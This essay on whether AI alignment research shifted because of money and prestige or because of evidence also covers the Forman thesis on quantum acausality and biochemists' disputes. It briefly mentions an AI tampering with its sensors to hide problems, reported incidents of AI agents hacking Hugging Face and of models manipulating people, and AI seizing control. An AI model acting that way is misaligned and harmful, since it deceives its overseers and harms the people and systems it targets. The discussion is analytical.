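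Some German-speaking scholars shared the culture but did little work on atoms. Two of them, the applied mathematician Richard von Mises and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, are among those Forman counts as converts. This supports Forman, since neither was trying to explain the helium spectrum. But both were developing theories of probability, which gave them another reason to be interested in laws that hold only on average.

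Albert Einstein and Max Planck are harder for either explanation to account for. They lived in Berlin and understood the problems of quantum theory as well as anyone, but they continued to defend causality, so culture and crisis together did not ensure that a physicist would give it up. Carson, Kojevnikov and Trischler (2011), in *The Forman Thesis*, point out that defenders of causality often sided with the Republic, as Einstein did, while some leaders of the quantum revolution allied with conservative opponents of rationalism. A historian could follow this up by comparing physicists with similar expertise but different politics.

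Comparisons over time are a bigger problem for Forman. Exner had suggested in 1908, before the war, that the laws of nature might hold only on average. The philosopher Michael Stöltzner places Exner in a Viennese tradition that goes back to the physicists Ernst Mach and Ludwig Boltzmann. Forman has made this rival account the subject of a research project, *An Empirico-Critical Examination of “Vienna Indeterminism”* (2021–22). Schrödinger had studied under Exner and credited him with the idea in a 1922 lecture in Zurich. Weimar culture does not explain how Schrödinger got the idea, although it might explain why he chose to lecture on it then.

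The culture may also have contributed to the crisis. Carson and colleagues describe how a sense of social breakdown encouraged talk of a "crisis in science", which led some scientists to question the foundations of their subjects. A German physicist might then have seen the helium spectrum as a sign that physics needed new principles, while a British physicist saw a hard calculation. In that case, part of the crisis would not have happened without the culture, just as the netting trials might not happen without the company's money. Even with complete records, historians could then give no definite answer to how much of the change was due to culture and how much to physics.

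Historians can still answer narrower questions. Physicists adopted quantum mechanics in place of Bohr's model largely because it predicted what they measured, and Weimar culture does little to explain that choice. It may do more to explain why they interpreted the new theory as acausal. When Forman wrote, most physicists regarded acausality as part of the theory, so his critics could treat it as a discovery. But David Bohm had published a causal version in 1952 that makes the same predictions, and Carson and colleagues describe how Bohm's and John Bell's work later made physicists more open to such alternatives. If the evidence never ruled out causality, something else must help to explain why physicists gave it up.

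Forman observes that historians of science still always signal reservations when they cite his study. According to Carson and colleagues, they have broadly accepted its lesson that local culture can influence the content of science, but this makes it harder to explain how such ideas spread abroad. Physicists in Britain and the United States also accepted the acausal interpretation, though they had no Spenglerian public to win over. A historian has to explain their acceptance by something that reached them too, such as the success of the theory's predictions or the prestige of Bohr's circle in Copenhagen.

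## Whether alignment research followed the money

Critics of AI alignment research say money, prestige and closeness to power drew the field towards prosaic work at the large AI companies. Defenders of that work say deep learning succeeded and researchers adapted to it. Asking which cause mattered more may be pointless, but a historian can examine the mechanisms and examples that each side gives one at a time.

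### The interest-based case

John Wentworth, a researcher who prefers theoretical approaches, explains the field's direction mainly by filtering, meaning which researchers stay and which leave. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) he imagines two new graduates with short grants. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when its overseers' sensors mislead them. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to policy work. Bob works on debate, a technique in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He gets some small results, feels he is making progress, and keeps his funding. His funders can see that he has produced something, though nobody can easily measure whether it has made AI safer. After enough years of this, most people still in the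 field work on problems that yield quick results, even though nobody has been greedy or changed their mind.

Wentworth thinks these are the wrong problems, and compares the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. But he acknowledges that the filter would work the same way if the easy problems were the right ones. The filter explains why Bob's kind of research survived, but Wentworth needs separate technical arguments to show that that research has little value.

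He also describes a patron called Sam, the head of an AI laboratory, who wants to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Sam needs a safety strategy, so he consults two thinkers called Eliezer and Paul. The names recall OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Paul Christiano. Eliezer thinks alignment is very hard and incompatible with a race to AGI. Paul's theory, read generously, sometimes allows racing, so Sam makes it company policy. The version that spreads among his staff is more permissive than Paul's own.

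Paul may have excellent reasons for his theory in this story. Sam's interest explains only why the company adopted his theory instead of Eliezer's, much as drug companies chose Morganroth because he already favoured their method. Wentworth offers no documents, and a historian would need to know what the real company considered and rejected to confirm the story. *A Rocket Interpretability Analogy* makes the related argument that companies have commercial reasons to steer idealistic researchers towards safety work that also improves products.

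Wentworth's third mechanism is psychological. Carol, another newcomer, notices that an AI system could tamper with its sensors and so hide the problems she wants to detect. She briefly wonders whether anyone could manage without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and turns back to something easier. She justifies the choice afterwards, and if someone argues her out of one justification, she finds another. Wentworth says that a workshop where people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game Baba Is You at the first attempt apparently produced this behaviour very reliably. If so, people flinch from hard problems even when no money is involved. That supports his mechanism, but it also means that flinching is not an interest-based explanation in the narrower sense. The mechanism is also hard to test, because Wentworth can treat any defence Carol gives of the easier problem as another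 rationalisation.

Richard Ngo, who worked at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and later at OpenAI, is more concerned with motivated reasoning. In *What just happened?* (August 2026) he recalls that many alignment researchers judged a project by whether it would advance alignment more than it advanced AI in general. This requires a researcher to imagine what would have happened without the project, and she can easily settle on the scenario that suits her.

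One of Ngo's examples is the "overhang" argument. If easy ways to improve AI go unused for years and someone then exploits them all at once, AI might advance dangerously fast, so it could be safer to use them now. Christiano applied this reasoning to investment in language models. Ngo observes that people applied it to whichever ingredient of AI progress they wanted to speed up, and assumed that some other ingredient would stay scarce. He suspects that many of them wanted to do something that felt important, and notes that such work often brings money, prestige and closeness to power.

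Even if an argument could suit anyone, people may not have accepted it for that reason. Ngo has better evidence in what researchers did. Some argued that large language models, which learn mostly by imitating human text, were a safer route to AGI than systems trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by pursuing rewards. Yet alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all later added reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to their language models. Ngo concludes that the safety argument was probably insincere. He is right to examine a choice where the stated reason and the company's interest favored different actions. But someone could sincerely think that adding a little reinforcement learning to a model trained by imitation is much less dangerous than building a system that learns everything from rewards.

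Ngo also writes that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He recently found that he had once voted strongly against a forum post on the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies, and he thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. This is the closest thing in the public record to the honest diaries of the blight case, though it concerns only one man, who wrote it after he had changed his mind.

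In comments under Ngo's essay, Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, wrote that hardly anyone consciously trades safety for money. He thinks people's beliefs shift until the rewarded work seems harmless or even helpful, and that intelligence doesn't protect them, because clever people produce cleverer justifications. He grants that some people can resist this, perhaps tens of those he knows. Another commenter wrote that he could probably earn ten times as much by making AI more capable, but didn't want to.

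Kulveit's own example is about filtering. In early 2023 his group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts. The members published none of this and went on with their theoretical work. They got almost no credit for holding back, and the group had trouble keeping people and raising money, although its funding has improved in 2026. Kulveit thinks the group might have grown and become better known if it had pursued those ideas. The field could have tilted toward groups that pursued such ideas even if no member of either kind of group changed their beliefs.

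Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, makes the broadest claim about belief. In a comment under his essay *Do Not Conquer What You Cannot Defend* (2026), he says that the field's general sense of how hard alignment is and how well the work is going largely reflects the incentives of the leading AI companies, because more than half of the people in AI safety, weighted by talent, work there. The unweighted figure is plausible. If company staff who adjust models after training are added to the posts in the field survey, they make up about 45% of the total, and any company staff already in the survey would raise the share. Nobody can check the weighting by talent. More importantly, a large share of company employees would produce this effect only if working for a company makes people more optimistic, and it may be that optimists are more willing to take the job.

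### The evidence-based case

In his argument for prosaic alignment, Christiano said that people might build AGI by extending known methods, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Nobody knew how to align such a system, and people might not learn how while building it, so researchers had good reason to study that case early. This argument does not assume that alignment is easy. Christiano disagreed with those who thought useful work had to wait until they knew more about what advanced AI would look like, and with researchers, many of them at MIRI, who thought aligning such a system was probably infeasible.

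His premise about known methods has held up well. Around 2018 Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic, wrote a long unpublished document arguing that enough computing power would take deep learning most of the way to AGI. Jan Leike made a similar case to DeepMind's safety team in 2019 and suggested that AGI was about six years off. They expected AGI too soon, but larger models built by familiar methods kept becoming more capable. Ngo grants that events have vindicated both the prosaic view of how AGI would arrive and Christiano's prediction that progress would be more gradual than Yudkowsky expected. This concession is stronger evidence than the same statement from a company, because it complicates Ngo's own case.

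Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, defended prosaic research itself in a long reply under *What just happened?*. Scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise AI systems at tasks too hard for people to check directly. Ngo had complained that Christiano and others put their effort into RLHF when their stated aim was something more ambitious. Marks answered that scientists need a simple baseline first. If a debate between AI systems seems to produce more truthful answers, nobody can tell whether the debate helped unless someone has measured what plain human feedback achieves, because debate also uses human judgements.

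Marks also thinks researchers should test their insights by trying to put them to practical use. His example is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, where he says many researchers in the field complain of shoddy work and illusory progress. If a supposed discovery about a network helps someone fix a fault in it, they have a reason to believe the discovery that doesn't depend on anyone's taste in theories. On this view, Bob's tangible results may be a reason to continue his work as well as a way to keep his grant. A reviewer of Wentworth's essay similarly argued that much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is a correct preference for problems people can make progress on.

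Finally, Marks points to gains. He thinks today's AI systems could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't. Their reasoning appears largely in ordinary language that people can monitor, and they are somewhat useful for tasks that no automatic test can score. He believes these advantages probably owe a lot to the decision to build AI from language models. Ngo replied that many things have gone better than expected, but mostly through luck. Marks agreed that luck played a part and that one has to separate it from the effects of safety research. He also conceded that the overhang arguments look bad in retrospect, and that people notice the effects of acting more easily than the effects of holding back.

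Some people have explained why they changed their minds about alignment. In *Dialogue*, an exchange about whether AI systems can acquire a concept of good, one participant describes three successive views. Until about 2012 he thought that a system superhuman in every kind of thinking would also be superhuman at morality. From 2016 he took the game-playing program AlphaZero as strong evidence that a system can have strategic skill without moral skill. He still thinks this is possible, but he now believes that the most efficient way to gain strategic skill involves learning nearly all human concepts, which makes alignment much easier than he had thought. These reasons bear on whether the new belief is true, so they could support an evidence-based explanation of the change. A historian would still have to ask whether they caused him to change his mind, but his earlier change towards pessimism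 makes it less likely that he simply believes whatever is convenient.

### Four changes

Wentworth mostly explains which research continues, Habryka discusses optimism about alignment, and Ngo discusses how researchers used the word "alignment". Christiano gave a reason to study a topic, and Marks says the work has produced useful results. They may disagree less than they seem to, because at least four things changed and they are not all discussing the same one.

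The first change is that people came to believe that known methods lead to advanced AI. Evidence explains this best. In 2018 and 2019, DeepMind had plenty of money and wanted to build AGI, but Ngo recalls that almost nobody there except its co-founder Shane Legg shared Leike's view. Several senior scientists thought that an AI would need to act in a real or simulated world. DeepMind built large language models after Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI knowing what that company's models could do. DeepMind wanted AGI both before and after it changed its mind, so that wish doesn't explain the change, but the new results might. This comparison is imperfect because Irving also brought news of a race, and the fear of losing one is an interest. Companies also paid for the large training runs that produced the evidence, though money could not guarantee that bigger models would work better.

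Someone can accept the first belief but reject the belief that prosaic methods will also align advanced AI. Ngo does, since he hopes to use a deeper theory of intelligence to align AGI that others build by known methods. The evidence for this second belief is also weaker. In MIRI's agenda for machine learning, Taylor and colleagues (2016) say that a solution has to work on systems much more capable than those of the time, and must not depend on the system failing to discover some fact or strategy. Good behaviour in today's models is some evidence that such a solution is possible. But Ngo points out that researchers have no reliable measure of how close an AI system is to being able to seize control, so a method could seem to work until it failed.

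Informed people can still read this evidence in opposite ways, which leaves more room for an incentive to affect their conclusions. Kulveit's and Habryka's claims are therefore most plausible here, though neither has shown that the incentive did affect those conclusions. Ngo describes a cause other than good evidence or money. When Christiano's predictions about AI progress came true, people took this as support for OpenAI's research directions and overall strategy, though neither followed from the predictions. It is also unclear how many people hold the optimistic belief. Christiano's argument gives a pessimist an equally good reason to do prosaic research, so the growth of that research is weak evidence that the people doing it expect to succeed.

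The third change is in where people work. An interest-based explanation is strongest here, because salaries and research budgets exist to attract people. But a historian should separate a researcher's choice of employer from her choice of subject. Money may well explain why she joined Anthropic rather than a charity that studies the same models. It explains less well why she studies language models rather than mathematical theories of agents, since charities also pay people to study language models. Evidence also plays a part in the choice of employer, because a researcher who wants to examine the most capable models will find them inside the companies.

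What people call alignment has also changed, and evidence alone can't explain the change, because a label is neither true nor false. Ngo's argument is strongest on this point. By 2021 OpenAI was developing WebGPT, a language model that could browse the web. Ngo remembers the project's leader, John Schulman, arguing that this was alignment research because a model that can look things up will be more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as WebGPT without the web. Anthropic's first paper presented building a general language assistant as a way to work on alignment directly. The company wanted such a product anyway, and calling the work alignment probably helped it recruit people who would not have worked on an ordinary product.

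Marks has an innocent explanation for some of this. Many visible faults in AI products, such as ignoring instructions, are alignment problems, so progress on alignment will nearly always make products better. A finitist would add that past uses of "alignment" never settled whether WebGPT counted. But Christiano did set a standard in *AI alignment topics*, an undated call for funding proposals, which asked for research that advances alignment more than it advances AI in general. A project can be judged against that standard, though this again requires imagining what would have happened without the project. A commenter on *What just happened?* described a partial check, a study called *Safetywashing*, which found that scores on about half of the safety tests it examined rose closely with general capability. Such tests may measure something valuable, but a higher score on them is poor evidence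 that a project favoured alignment over capability.

### ChatGPT as a common cause

Much of the argument about timing concerns the growth of prosaic alignment work after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Critics can point to the money that arrived and defenders to what the models could do, but ChatGPT brought both at the same time. It showed a very large audience that a language model trained with human feedback could follow instructions on almost any subject. In early 2023, in the discussion of Christiano's essay on RLHF, Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an investment of about 10 billion dollars, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. If a doctoral student switched from decision theory to language models in 2023, the date fits either explanation equally well.

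ChatGPT came partly from alignment research, so the field helped create the evidence and incentives that later influenced it. Researchers dispute how much it helped. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends his reasons for working on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good conversations. Ngo disagrees, citing OpenAI's report that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with human feedback to those of a model more than a hundred times its size. Beth Barnes noted that this comparison may make the small model look better than it is, because it had been trained to please the same judges.

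Even if ChatGPT needed RLHF, it may not have needed alignment researchers. Christiano argued in a reply under his essay that Schulman's team would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. As with the traveller with two enemies, a second cause may have been ready to produce the same result if the first had not. This matters more for deciding whether alignment researchers are to blame for the race than for explaining why the field changed, since ChatGPT would have brought evidence and money together whoever had built it.

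A historian can try to separate the two explanations by looking at the years before 2022. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016) listed five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning, such as how to stop a system from causing harmful side effects. The billions invested after ChatGPT's release cannot explain a paper that came out six years earlier. Company salaries might, because four of its six authors worked at Google or OpenAI. Ngo also recalls that Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, became active in the field at about the time the empirical turn began. So money and deep learning also arrived together in 2016, on a smaller scale.

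MIRI is a better test because its reputation rested on agent foundations. Yet in 2016 Taylor and colleagues at MIRI drew up the agenda of eight research areas for aligning advanced machine learning systems. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk from the same year, took up the problem, named by Christiano, of how an overseer can judge work when the system that produced it may be hiding something, such as plagiarism in a story. When people with a stake in a rival approach move in the same direction as everyone else, a shared reason becomes more likely. A shared funder could also explain the move, since Open Philanthropy kept the agenda among its own files. But money for alignment did not always favour ordinary machine learning. Christiano expected his funds to go to topics outside the usual machine learning paradigms or to researchers with unusual backgrounds.

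By December 2021, when Filan (2021) interviewed him, Christiano had left OpenAI for the Alignment Research Center, where he was still looking for ways to align future machine learning systems. So an OpenAI salary was not keeping him on the subject, and he had made this choice a year before ChatGPT. Like the pathologist's decision to stay with theory B after her patron died, his move is better evidence of what sustained his view than of how he came to it. His reputation was also still tied to the approach.

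### What sustained agent foundations

By the symmetry principle, historians who look for grants and prestige behind prosaic alignment should also ask why some researchers stayed with agent foundations.

They did not stay for the money, but status is also an interest, and different circles award it differently. In the discussion under *What just happened?*, Habryka says that among the people immediately around him, having worked for a leading AI company badly damages someone's reputation, while they greatly respect Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician known for agent foundations. Another participant says he deliberately keeps his distance from company employees. A third complains that former company staff are invited to give talks while people like Garrabrant go unnoticed. Each may be right about their own circle. A theorist who moved to OpenAI might therefore have lost the respect of his friends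 even as he gained a salary.

Researchers' skills can also give them an interest in a theory. In Pickering's account, physicists preferred the theory that gave them a use for their training, and someone who has spent ten years on the mathematics of agents has a similar reason to think that alignment needs it. Wentworth says that real progress requires roughly the ability of a physicist with a doctorate, and that such people see ways to make progress where others see none. This could be true, but it also flatters mathematically gifted newcomers.

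Filtering affects this side as well. If researchers like Alice give up a hard problem because they have no results, those who remain will include people who can live on little money and people who are not discouraged by a lack of results. A survey would then find strong conviction among agent foundations researchers even if only a small fraction of the people who studied their arguments found them convincing. Their conviction is therefore no better as evidence than high numbers on the other side.

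Researchers may still have chosen their work for good reasons. Carol's worry about tampered sensors is a real difficulty, and someone could work on it for years simply because nobody has answered it. Ngo says he began with very different work and gradually came to think agent foundations important. The pursuit of money doesn't easily explain that change, though he acknowledges that he argues from a position of prestige and money that he gained at OpenAI. Perhaps his savings removed a financial pressure, and he was then persuaded by the arguments. He also admits that he finds it hard to explain to outsiders why he thinks the field is making important progress. Marks doubts that decision theory is in better shape than interpretability, but has no practical test to check this.

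Agent foundations stayed at a handful of conference papers a year while the rest of the field multiplied. One explanation, based on interests, is that companies had no product that needed it. Another, based partly on evidence, is that it had few results outsiders could judge. By Wentworth's own account, most new recruits could not have done the work, so more money might not have made agent foundations grow much.

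### What to look for

The table gives observations that would favour each kind of explanation for the four changes.

| Change | Would favour evidence | Would favour interest |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that known methods lead to advanced AI | People with a stake in other methods changed their minds soon after particular results | Only people with something to gain changed their minds, though others saw the same results |
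| Belief that prosaic methods will align it | People keep the same estimate when they join or leave a company, and lower it when a method fails | Estimates rise after hiring and fall after departure, without new results |
| Where people work | Researchers with secure funding elsewhere also moved, to get access to models | Moves follow pay and vacancies, and people return to old topics when grants allow |
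| What people call alignment | Outsiders who don't know who did the work classify it in the same way | Managers approve a project for commercial reasons and add the label later |

A historian could start with the dated estimates of alignment's difficulty that many researchers posted on public forums before any company hired them. She could compare these posts with what the same people wrote later, as Holman and Bruner did with Morganroth's papers. She should include people who turned down job offers, because everyone's optimism may have risen in the same years.

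Even a clear rise in optimism after hiring would be hard to interpret, because employees see results that outsiders do not. Marks says he now publishes less of his research than he used to, partly because it involves Anthropic's private training methods and partly because some of it would improve rival products. An employee's new optimism might therefore come from evidence that her employer keeps secret, or from her salary. People who leave a company provide a way to distinguish these explanations, since they keep what they learned there but lose the salary. If their optimism lasts, the secret evidence is the better explanation, unless they still own shares.

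## How each side explains the other's beliefs

Critics and defenders of the AI companies both tend to attribute their own views to evidence and their opponents' views to interest. Scientists in other fields do this too. In the best-known study of the habit, the sociologists Nigel Gilbert and Michael Mulkay interviewed biochemists about a long dispute in their field. *Accounting for error*, a chapter of their book *Opening Pandora's Box* (1984), presents the results.

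### Biochemists on their opponents' errors

The dispute was about how cells use the energy from food to make ATP, the molecule that fuels most of their activity. Many biochemists thought the energy passed through a compound nobody had yet found. According to the rival chemiosmotic theory, the energy drives protons across a membrane inside the cell, and ATP forms as they flow back. Peter Mitchell won the 1978 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this theory. Gilbert and Mulkay changed everyone's name, so their interviewees call the theory Spencer's.

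The 34 interviews contained 65 passages in which a scientist discussed correct and mistaken theories and explained why somebody had held the mistaken one. In 60 of these passages, the speaker presented his own view as simply what the experiments showed, and explained the other view by personality, loyalty, ambition or another influence from outside the laboratory. In at most five passages, the speaker explained both views in the same way.

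Miller, who supported the chemiosmotic theory, said that he had no personal stake and so found it easy to follow the evidence, while the theory's opponents had reputations invested in the older theory. Another supporter said that one opponent had built his whole career on attacking Spencer. Among the opponents, Pugh said that no evidence for the theory would survive close examination, and that people believed it as they believe a religion, because their parents had. Gowan attributed much of the theory's success to little grey books in which Spencer had set out his ideas without peer review.

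Two supporters said Gowan had never understood the theory because prejudice or dislike kept him from making the effort. Yet one of them also called him brilliant, and other interviewees described him as scrupulous and very hard-working. His experiments had also raised difficulties for the theory that took both camps considerable work to resolve.

Some speakers had an explanation for error ready before they knew who was wrong. Roberts was not sure whether Spencer was right about how many protons cross the membrane for each molecule of ATP. He said that Spencer's opponents had rushed their experiments if Spencer was right, and that Spencer's intuition had misled him if he was wrong. Laboratory records might show whether the opponents had been careless, but Roberts expected to judge this from the correct number of protons. Bloor complained that historians likewise decide which belief was right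 before they look for a suitable cause.

Pugh thought referees could keep an error alive indefinitely by demanding one more experiment after another. When the interviewer asked how Spencer had overcome the earlier orthodoxy, Pugh answered that it had taken a long time and violent battles, but also that Spencer's theory explained things nobody else could. To explain why nobody was adopting his own theory, Pugh again blamed the people in control.

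These accusations may still have been true. Anyone who thinks the evidence is clear has to explain why competent people disagree, and some of those people may really have been protecting their reputations. But if scientists make such accusations whether or not they are true, an accusation is hardly evidence against the person accused. Gilbert and Mulkay point out that anyone who believed them all would have to conclude that every major contributor to the field was incompetent and swayed by unscientific influences. One biochemist explained his opponents in the same way in a letter agreeing to be interviewed, so the interviewers' questions did not create the pattern.

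Gilbert and Mulkay go further and say that sociologists have no independent way to tell reliable accounts from unreliable ones. That seems too pessimistic, since the trouble Gowan's experiments caused is a reason to doubt that he failed to understand the theory. In a passage Shapin quotes in *Talking History*, Gilbert and Mulkay allow historians to keep writing their own accounts, and ask them to study how participants talk as well.

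### The bias blind spot

Psychologists have found a related habit in people with no scientific theory to defend. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross described eight common biases to Stanford students and asked how much each bias affected them and how much it affected the average American. The students rated themselves as less biased. In a second study, students compared themselves with their peers on various good and bad qualities, and most rated themselves better than average. The researchers then explained that people tend to overrate themselves in this way. Of the students who had rated themselves better than average, 63% still said their ratings were accurate, and another 13% thought they had been too modest.

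The finding has held up. *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (Chandrashekar et al., 2021) reports three experiments, with 969 people in total, that repeated two of the original studies. Participants rated themselves as less biased than others by about one standard deviation, which is a large effect in psychology and similar to the original one. In a study by Scopelliti and colleagues (2015), only one of 661 people admitted to being more biased than average. Intelligence doesn't seem to protect people from this. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found that people who did better on cognitive tests had blind spots at least as large as everyone else's, which fits Kulveit's remark that clever people produce cleverer justifications.

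Pronin argues that people judge their own bias by introspection and other people's by their behavior. Since bias mostly works unnoticed, someone who searches her own thoughts for it finds nothing and concludes in good faith that she is objective. She can't see her opponent's thoughts, but she can see that his conclusions fit his financial interests.

These experiments show that a researcher's sense of her own objectivity is poor evidence for it. They cannot show which side of a dispute is more biased, so she may still be right that her opponents are less objective than she is.

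### Accusations of interest over AI

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, publicly warning that AI could kill everyone, and people on several sides began to explain one another's motives. The investor David Sacks, who became President Trump's AI adviser in 2025, had accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to get regulation that suited it. He now suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). The next day, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reported that allies of the company were backing organisations that warn of AI's harms.

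*Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a political committee, while it was pressing Congress to regulate the AI industry. Some members of Congress suspected that the company wanted to shut out its competitors. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, told the newspaper that regulation benefits a company by hindering its rivals.

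Other people say the companies have reasons to play down danger. Habryka, for example, claims that company incentives shape the field's optimism. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, says in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety. But he is describing what companies do, and a company can underinvest in safety even if everyone who works there is frightened.

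Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that important staff members still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

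This is a problem for the view that salaries make company staff optimistic. A critic can answer that alarm is also good for business, since it makes the product sound powerful and helps bring in rules that smaller rivals will struggle to meet. Either explanation may be true of particular people. But a critic who attributes reassuring statements to salaries and alarming ones to corporate strategy could have explained whatever Hubinger said. By Ylikoski's standard, the company's interest explains why Hubinger agreed with Coxon instead of contradicting him only if Hubinger would have contradicted him without that interest.

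A more specific accusation would be easier to test. If the warnings were part of a plan to win regulation, they should support the particular laws Anthropic wanted, and the people who issued them should have had some contact with the people lobbying for those laws. Hubinger's remark that the company has no plan fits badly with such a strategy, because a hostile regulator could quote it.

### Whether Bengio argues from incentives

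Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published the open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) on 8 October 2026. It asks researchers who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies, and its argument is partly about incentives. He says that chief executives face pressure from shareholders, the pursuit of profit and the race they believe they are in. He also says that safety work inside the companies sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

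Bengio does not say that researchers think AI is safe because someone pays them to think so. He declines to judge those who stay, and grants that they have access to information and resources that outsiders lack. He also quotes Coxon, who says colleagues stay out of fatalism. They accept that the race is happening and try to make their own work as safe as they can. Bengio's main premise is that no company or country is prepared to build AI safely. If that is true, it is an equally good reason to leave a company with no shareholders.

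Bengio attributes motivated reasoning to only one researcher, himself. He writes that for a long time he played down his colleagues' warnings so that he could keep doing the work he loved, until ChatGPT made this too hard to sustain. His example shows that the interest behind a belief need not be money. Like the biochemists, he attributes the view he rejects to motive and the view he holds to evidence, but the mistaken opponent in his account is his former self. Ngo does something similar when he calls his past self sycophantic.

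A sceptic could ask how Bengio benefits from his present view. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany committed more than 200 million dollars to its work in the month he wrote the letter. He tells his readers that LawZero needs people like them, so the letter is partly a recruitment notice. LawZero cannot have caused Bengio's change of mind, which came more than two years before he founded it, but it now gives him a reason not to change back. He tells readers about the money himself, so they can easily take this into account.

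### The reviews of Wentworth's essay

Wentworth knew that his account of why researchers choose easy problems would offend them. In *The Field of AI Alignment* he apologises for speculating about how they are "being stupid internally", and admits that this is unfair. He says a fair version would first answer every researcher's reasons for thinking their work useful, but would run to hundreds of pages. Instead, he links to technical arguments elsewhere and takes it as given that most of the field is working on the wrong things.

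In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" for assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining how he came to make the mistake. Wentworth does not quite do this, because he offers arguments elsewhere. But his explanation depends on those arguments, and a reader who finds them unconvincing may doubt that there is an error to explain.

One reader who later reviewed the essay objects to "armchair psychologizing" about which mental deficits cause one's opponents to disagree. This complaint about method is fair, because Wentworth could observe that people had worked on an easier problem, but not that they had flinched from a harder one. Another critical passage says he is wrong about checkable facts, such as the technical background of people in a well-known training programme for alignment researchers. The reviewer then offers psychological explanations too, guessing that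 the essay got its high score because it was provocative. To the reviewer, most of it reads like the complaint of someone who likes physics and dislikes other people's taste in research. The same reviewer agrees that company staff have incentives to think alignment is easy.

A more favourable reviewer calls the flinching model insightful and the essay very important if true, but still disagrees with Wentworth about how to do research. The reviewer thinks people can do excellent work by following their curiosity without aiming directly at the hardest problem. A researcher could therefore choose an easier problem out of curiosity, without flinching from the harder one. To distinguish curiosity from flinching, one would have to see what she does when the easier problem stops being interesting, or when somebody shows her a way into the harder one.

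### When a motive matters

The genetic fallacy is inferring that a belief is false from how someone came to hold it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake with its tail in its mouth. The dream was not evidence about benzene, but chemists tested the idea and confirmed it. Similarly, anyone who can check the premises of an argument about AI, and whether the conclusion follows, doesn't need to know who is paying the person who made it. If Carol's worry about tampered sensors is sound, it is still sound when a theorist who needs a grant raises it.

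Motives matter when readers have to take something on trust. Suppose an employee knows whether an AI system is safe and must publicly call it safe or unsafe. Before she speaks, an outsider thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. The table uses invented figures to show what he should conclude from her statement if she has no stake in the matter, if her employer rewards reassurance, or if an audience rewards warnings.

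| Employee's situation | Says "safe" if it is safe | Says "safe" if it is not | Chance it is safe after she reassures | Chance it is unsafe after she warns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | 95% | 20% | 83% | 94% |
| Rewarded for reassuring | 98% | 70% | 58% | 94% |
| Rewarded for warning | 60% | 10% | 86% | 69% |

In the second row, for example, the employee reassures the public in 98 of 100 cases where the system is safe and in 70 of 100 where it is not. The system is therefore safe in 98 of the 168 cases where she reassures the public, or 58%. The reward has made her reassurance nearly worthless, but it is still very slight evidence that the system is safe. People who treat an interested party's statement as evidence for the opposite are therefore making a mistake. Her warnings are as informative as they would be without the reward, because she would seldom give one unless something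 was wrong.

Selected evidence raises a different problem, as the drug trials showed, and critics of the AI companies select evidence too. Benton supports his warning with two recent incidents, one in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face and one in which Anthropic's models manipulated people on the internet. Both are alarming, and Benton's selecting them doesn't change that. But a reader can't tell how often AI agents do such things without knowing how many agents were running and how hard anyone looked for incidents.

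Motives matter most for judgements that nobody can check, such as how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or whether a line of research is bringing anyone closer to a solution. An expert who gives such a judgement is asking people to trust how she weighs many considerations. Her motives could bias her view of each one too slightly to notice and still change her overall conclusion a great deal. People can reasonably discount her judgement if she has something to gain from it, but nobody can check how large the discount should be.

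Ngo applies this to himself in the discussion under *What just happened?*, where he says that his money and prestige from OpenAI should make readers more sceptical of him and of the strategies he recommends. He worries that he may be prescribing what his past self needed, and that other people could overdo it. His savings are irrelevant to his claim that alignment researchers joined the WebGPT project, since other people who were there can confirm or deny it. But they do matter when he says that it is fine for the field to stay small and exclude people who cannot give up money and status, because he is judging a sacrifice that he no longer has to make.

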